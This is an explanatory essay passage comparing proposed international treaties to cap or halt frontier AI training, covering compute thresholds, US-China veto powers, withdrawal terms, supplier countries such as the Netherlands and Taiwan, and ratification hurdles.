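Amodei wants an extra year or two before companies build much more capable systems. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, wants governments to forbid such systems until someone has shown how to build them safely, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text in fifteen articles. The United States and China would run the agreement, and other countries would join on terms those two control.

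The researchers concede that neither government would accept this today. They wrote the text as a starting point in case leaders come to share their view of the danger.

### A cap below existing models

The draft limits training runs by the number of operations, or calculations, used to train a model. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would have stopped it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using them but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

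The cap is low partly because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, and partly because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third every year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today, close to the scale of the largest models of 2025. The draft therefore also bans research that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose AI, and research into better AI chips.

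To make the cap enforceable, the treaty would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would have to run continuously for two years to reach the cap.

### A council of two

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. American and Chinese inspectors must both attend any training run that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and approve it in writing, so a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would normally need a Chinese inspector's written approval.

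Other members can recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees. The council must also approve each challenge inspection of a suspected site. Approval requires consensus, so the United States and China, unlike other members, could each block an inspection on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services.

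None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles explains how a country joins. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks, and think the US and China could bring in nearly all the rest by offering security and access to AI hardware and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to a country that stayed out, and might stop it from renting computing power. If that country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

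A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. A government with doubts might therefore prefer never to join, since leaving later would put its existing industry at risk. The threat of force might deter a small country, but any government would hesitate to bomb a data centre in India, which has nuclear weapons, and no one could enforce the exit terms against the United States or China.

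### Two looser designs

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in their review, government AI safety institutes would set a threshold and test any model above it during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the work. The treaty would not ban large models in advance.

This gives other countries a larger role, because many have institutes or could share a regional one. But an institute may be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Washington would then have to accept a Chinese institute's findings on Chinese models, and Beijing would have to accept an American institute's findings on American models. China also has no single official institute, though five organisations there together do similar work.

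Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a cap on training should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, and that some weaker countries haven't.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | United States and China | Must include the United States and China | NATO members and China |
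| Main limit | No training above 10^24 operations | A pause if institutes find a model too risky | A cap on training, at a level still to be set |
| Who can relax it | The two powers, by consensus | The institutes | The members, on conditions a new organisation proposes |
| Duration | Until development is safe | No term set | Five years, then two more or an end |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | None set | 4 months |

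Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume its own work as the rival's site opened. Under a 12-month rule, the rival's site would operate for eight months before the member could resume.

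A short notice period for withdrawal also helps a member that wants to race, because the others have less time to react. Finke accepts this only because he assumes there are capable countries outside the treaty. If there were none, he wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause at all.

His list of signatories has a serious gap because NATO includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which make most of the world's advanced chips.

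### Dean Ball's questions

In March 2026, four months before he signed the employees' letter, Dean Ball put five questions to people who want to pause or stop AI. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduced them. In short, he asked:

1. What has to happen before a US–China agreement can end, who decides, and what if only one side thinks it has happened?
2. Would the United States need capital controls to stop its investors from paying for chip plants, data centres and laboratories in other countries?
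3. Would it have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers?
4. What should advocates make of the fact that autocracies commonly use such measures?
5. Does all this mean that every country able to host large data centres has to sign?

Scher and colleagues had already answered the first of these questions. Their council needs consensus to relax the limits, so the limits stay if the two sides disagree. Finke's agreement lapses after five years unless its members agree on new terms or a short extension. A government that is sure of the danger will prefer the first rule, but the governments that still have to be persuaded are the doubtful ones, and they will prefer the second. That favours a fixed term, like the one that helped win West Germany and Italy over to the NPT. Finke admits that companies confident of the end date would spend the last years preparing to race.

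The draft's main defence against investment moving abroad is that investors can't build much in a country that can't buy chips. It also bars members from letting anyone fund prohibited research abroad, a narrow form of capital control. American politics would make even that difficult. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, recounted that some Republicans wanted limits on American investment in Chinese technology, while others rejected them as an expansion of government power. Congress couldn't agree on a law, and Biden acted without one. Congress passed limits in December 2025, but they apply only to China and a few other adversaries. A US–China halt would need them to cover investment in friendly countries too, such as Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

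Researchers are harder to control than money because they carry their knowledge with them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose that governments interview these people and track where they work, and they cite a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying 500 people $2 million each per year to stay out of forbidden work would cost $1 billion annually, far less than the industry spends on data centres.

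The United States has also restricted such work abroad without restricting anyone's passport. In October 2022 it barred its citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some of them left their jobs there. But many researchers at American laboratories are foreigners. A rule like this would not cover them once they had gone home, and only their own governments could stop them.

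Scher and colleagues answer the charge of autocracy by arguing that the present course is worse, since a few people could end up controlling a superintelligence and nobody could remove them. That will persuade only someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon. Their stronger argument is that democracies already license exports and keep nuclear research secret. But people who work on secret weapons chose to, and a ban on AI research would restrict thousands of people who made no such choice.

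They answer yes to the fifth question. They think a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a halt by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. So they and Ball agree that two countries aren't enough, but disagree about how hard it would be to bring in the others.

### How soon a third country could pass the cap

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters in 2025. The United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in it, China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%. The dataset misses many clusters and the shares have probably changed since, but 10% of such a large total is still a lot of chips.

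In November 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department allowed a company in the United Arab Emirates to buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Each can do roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100, so together they equal about 88,000 H100s. If the company installed them all and ran them at half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates, it would pass the cap of 10^24 operations in a little over three hours.

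| Chips (in H100s) | Time to 10^24 (the cap) | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

Many countries could therefore break the cap within days, but the resulting model would be no more capable than those that already exist. The last two columns matter more. The largest models of 2025 took several times 10^26 operations to train, so a country would need tens of thousands of chips to match them in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but aren't sure about one with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need years to train a model more capable than existing ones.

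For now, then, the agreement would need the countries with tens of thousands of chips, but not Vanuatu, Ball's example of a country that needn't sign. More countries would have to join if research continued outside the agreement. If that research cut the operations needed to a third each year, a job that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 4 × 10^25 after three years. A site with 10,000 chips could then finish in six weeks what would now take three years. Progress would probably be slower than that with American and Chinese laboratories closed, unless their researchers had moved to countries outside the agreement.

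### Barrett on joining and staying out

The economist Scott Barrett has long studied why countries join environmental treaties. No world government can force them to, so in his account an agreement has to enforce itself, meaning that no member gains by leaving and enough outsiders gain by joining. Many treaties fail this test because outsiders enjoy the benefits, such as a cooler climate, without doing their share.

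Suppose joining an AI agreement would cost a middle-sized country $5 billion a year in lost business and give it extra safety worth $1 billion a year. It will stay out no matter how many others join. Now suppose members refuse to sell chips and AI services to outsiders, which costs the country $3 billion a year for each superpower that takes part. If only the United States is a member, joining is worth $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion cost. If China is a member too, joining is worth $7 billion, so the country joins, and exclusion then hurts the remaining outsiders a little more.

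Barrett describes this kind of tipping point in the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-members. It is the best theoretical argument for starting with the United States and China, since few countries could manage without both as suppliers. But the two would have to carry out the threat to cut off trade, which would cost them sales. The threat would also fail against a country that cares more about AI than about trade, or that makes something the members can't do without.

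In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguishes problems that depend on everyone's combined effort, such as climate change, from those in which one failure can undo everything. Eradicating smallpox was the second kind of problem, because the virus could have spread again from the last infected country. Richer countries helped poorer ones eliminate it. A ban on superintelligence would resemble smallpox eradication more than climate change, except that a government might be unwilling rather than unable to cooperate.

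In a less encouraging experiment, which Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, groups of players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Most groups succeeded when they knew exactly how much was enough, but hardly any did when the threshold was uncertain. Governments would face an uncertain threshold too, because nobody knows how many operations are too many for an AI model. They could agree on a limit of 10^24, but each would suspect that a little more was safe.

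### The countries nobody can replace

A few countries have more influence than their share of computing power suggests, because they make something that every large AI data centre needs.

| Country | What it controls | What Scher and colleagues' draft could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips, which no other company makes | American and Chinese approval for every sale, even to another member |
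| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips, and nearly all the coating machines used alongside ASML's | The same approval, and a ban on research into better AI chips |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make about 90% of the most advanced processors | A ceiling on production, and inspection data going to Beijing |
| South Korea | Most of the high-speed memory in AI chips, from SK Hynix and Samsung | A ceiling on production |
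| Hosts of large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia | Chips that are already installed | Foreign monitoring, and no large training runs |

An agreement needs both the suppliers and the hosts, because the suppliers decide how much computing power the world will have in five years and the hosts control the chips already in place. AI chips last only a few years, so a country cut off by the suppliers would gradually lose its capacity, but it could still do a great deal of training before then. China has begun to build its own supply chain, though it is still behind. As it catches up, the current suppliers will lose influence, and China could equip countries outside the agreement if it later withdrew.

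Taiwan is the most difficult case. Beijing claims the island and would refuse to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the NPT, which Taiwan hasn't joined but says it observes. The IAEA inspects Taiwan under an arrangement that includes the United States. But the IAEA must protect the industrial secrets its inspectors learn, whereas the draft would require its technical body to give everything it collects to both Washington and Beijing. TSMC would therefore be opening its factories to inspections whose results go to Beijing, the government most eager to copy its technology and one that threatens to take the island by force. The arrangement might work if the inspectors could withhold manufacturing secrets, as inspectors can under the chemical weapons treaty.

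### Pressure, benefits and a vote

Pressure can work on supplier countries, as it did when Washington got the Netherlands and Japan to help with its export controls. Joint pressure from Washington and Beijing would be harder to resist, because a small country usually copes with pressure from one by turning to the other for support. But a government that gives in to pressure has little reason to inspect its own companies carefully.

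The draft mainly benefits members by letting them keep using AI chips under supervision. That may be enough for a country that mostly buys AI, but it offers little to one that sells chipmaking equipment. ASML sold about €28 billion of machines and services in 2024, and much of its value rests on the expectation that chips will keep improving. The Netherlands would probably want guaranteed purchases or direct compensation, and American taxpayers might have to pay part of the cost. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives. They describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international body certifies countries that meet its standards, and certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

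Giving a country a vote costs less money but slows decisions. Scher and colleagues leave room for more council members, including states with specific leverage over AI, and let the council invite others to its discussions. West Germany accepted a similar consultative role in NATO's nuclear planning. Giving the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the Emirates full seats would mean six vetoes instead of two. If each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting a necessary change, the chance of consensus would fall from 81% to 53%. The IAEA avoids this problem by reserving board seats for countries with advanced nuclear industries and deciding most matters by majority. The United States and China probably wouldn't accept majority rule over their own laboratories, but they might accept it for chip sales and inspections elsewhere.

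The best-known initiatives from the supplier states are much milder than any of these drafts. Japan led the G7 talks that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of conferences on military AI, which have led to non-binding declarations. None of these initiatives limits training. That fits the suppliers' interests, since less training would mean fewer chip sales, and it suggests that they would join a halt reluctantly and want something in return.

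### Two first, allies first, or everyone at once

Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with the United States and China. The two countries would issue a joint declaration, then warn each other of large training runs, then test ways of checking how chips are used, and only then adopt the full agreement with other countries. PauseAI, a campaign group, would also start with these two, followed by the EU. This order suits Trump's preference for a deal between two leaders, and it is the quickest way to reach Barrett's tipping point, if that exists.

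The United States and China could end up stopping their own laboratories before they knew whether other countries would do the same. They could protect themselves by delaying the cap until enough countries had joined. If the treaty required members to hold 90% of the world's AI computing power before the cap took effect, the two could meet that threshold by themselves, according to the shares in Pilz's dataset. At 95%, they would also need countries with half of the remaining computing power. The higher threshold would reassure them more, but it would let a country with a few large data centres demand a reward for joining, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol.

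Amodei's plan starts with democratic allies. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control most of the chip supply chain and already coordinate some export controls, so they could begin tracking chips without China's agreement. But they would have little reason to stop training on their own. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and it would lose that lead if the allies alone halted for longer. Beijing also treated Amodei's essay as a plan to contain China, and would probably see an agreement it had no part in writing the same way. The allies could therefore prepare the inspections first, but the cap on training could not begin until China joined.

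Negotiating with everyone from the start would give smaller countries a fair hearing and leave fewer of them outside, but it would take years. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and in May 2025 they adopted a text that leaves each government in charge of its own health policy. Four years of research would cut the number of operations needed to train a given AI model by a factor of 81, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

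Starting with the United States and China looks the most practical of the three approaches, provided they consult suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan before settling the text. The United States and the Soviet Union finished most of the NPT before they had satisfied West Germany and Japan, and then waited years for both to join. An AI agreement that left the suppliers until last might be out of date before they joined.

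### Who would have to ratify it

Scher and colleagues refer repeatedly to their agreement's "entry into force", but no article defines that term or mentions ratification. They note that Congress would have to pass laws to carry out the agreement, as it did for the chemical weapons treaty, and that the government might have to compensate owners whose chips it took. Scholefield and colleagues call their proposal a treaty without explaining how countries would approve it. They accept that the public and politicians may first have to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only after AI has done real harm. Finke's recommendations deal with how an agreement ends.

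In the United States, Scher and colleagues' draft would almost certainly need either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a law passed by both houses. It limits what the military can build, gives Chinese officials a veto over American companies, and requires members not to retaliate when another member attacks a data centre as the treaty allows. No president could credibly claim the power to promise all that alone. The draft's ban on research would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The nearest precedent is the secrecy rule for nuclear weapons research, but the government dropped the leading case on that rule in 1979, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is constitutional.

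The amendment rule would cause trouble in every legislature because, once a country had ratified, the United States and China could change its obligations without asking its parliament again. American senators would object too, because a president could agree with Beijing on a stricter or looser treaty than the one they had approved. The drafters could limit these objections by letting the council adjust technical thresholds quickly and sending larger changes back for ratification, though raising a threshold a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^26, would also be a policy decision.

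Finke's version would be easier to approve. Its five-year term matches that of the 1972 agreement on strategic arms, which Congress approved by passing a law. That route would need fewer Republican senators than a treaty. But China might value a five-year promise less than a permanent one, because the agreement would expire within one or two American presidential terms.
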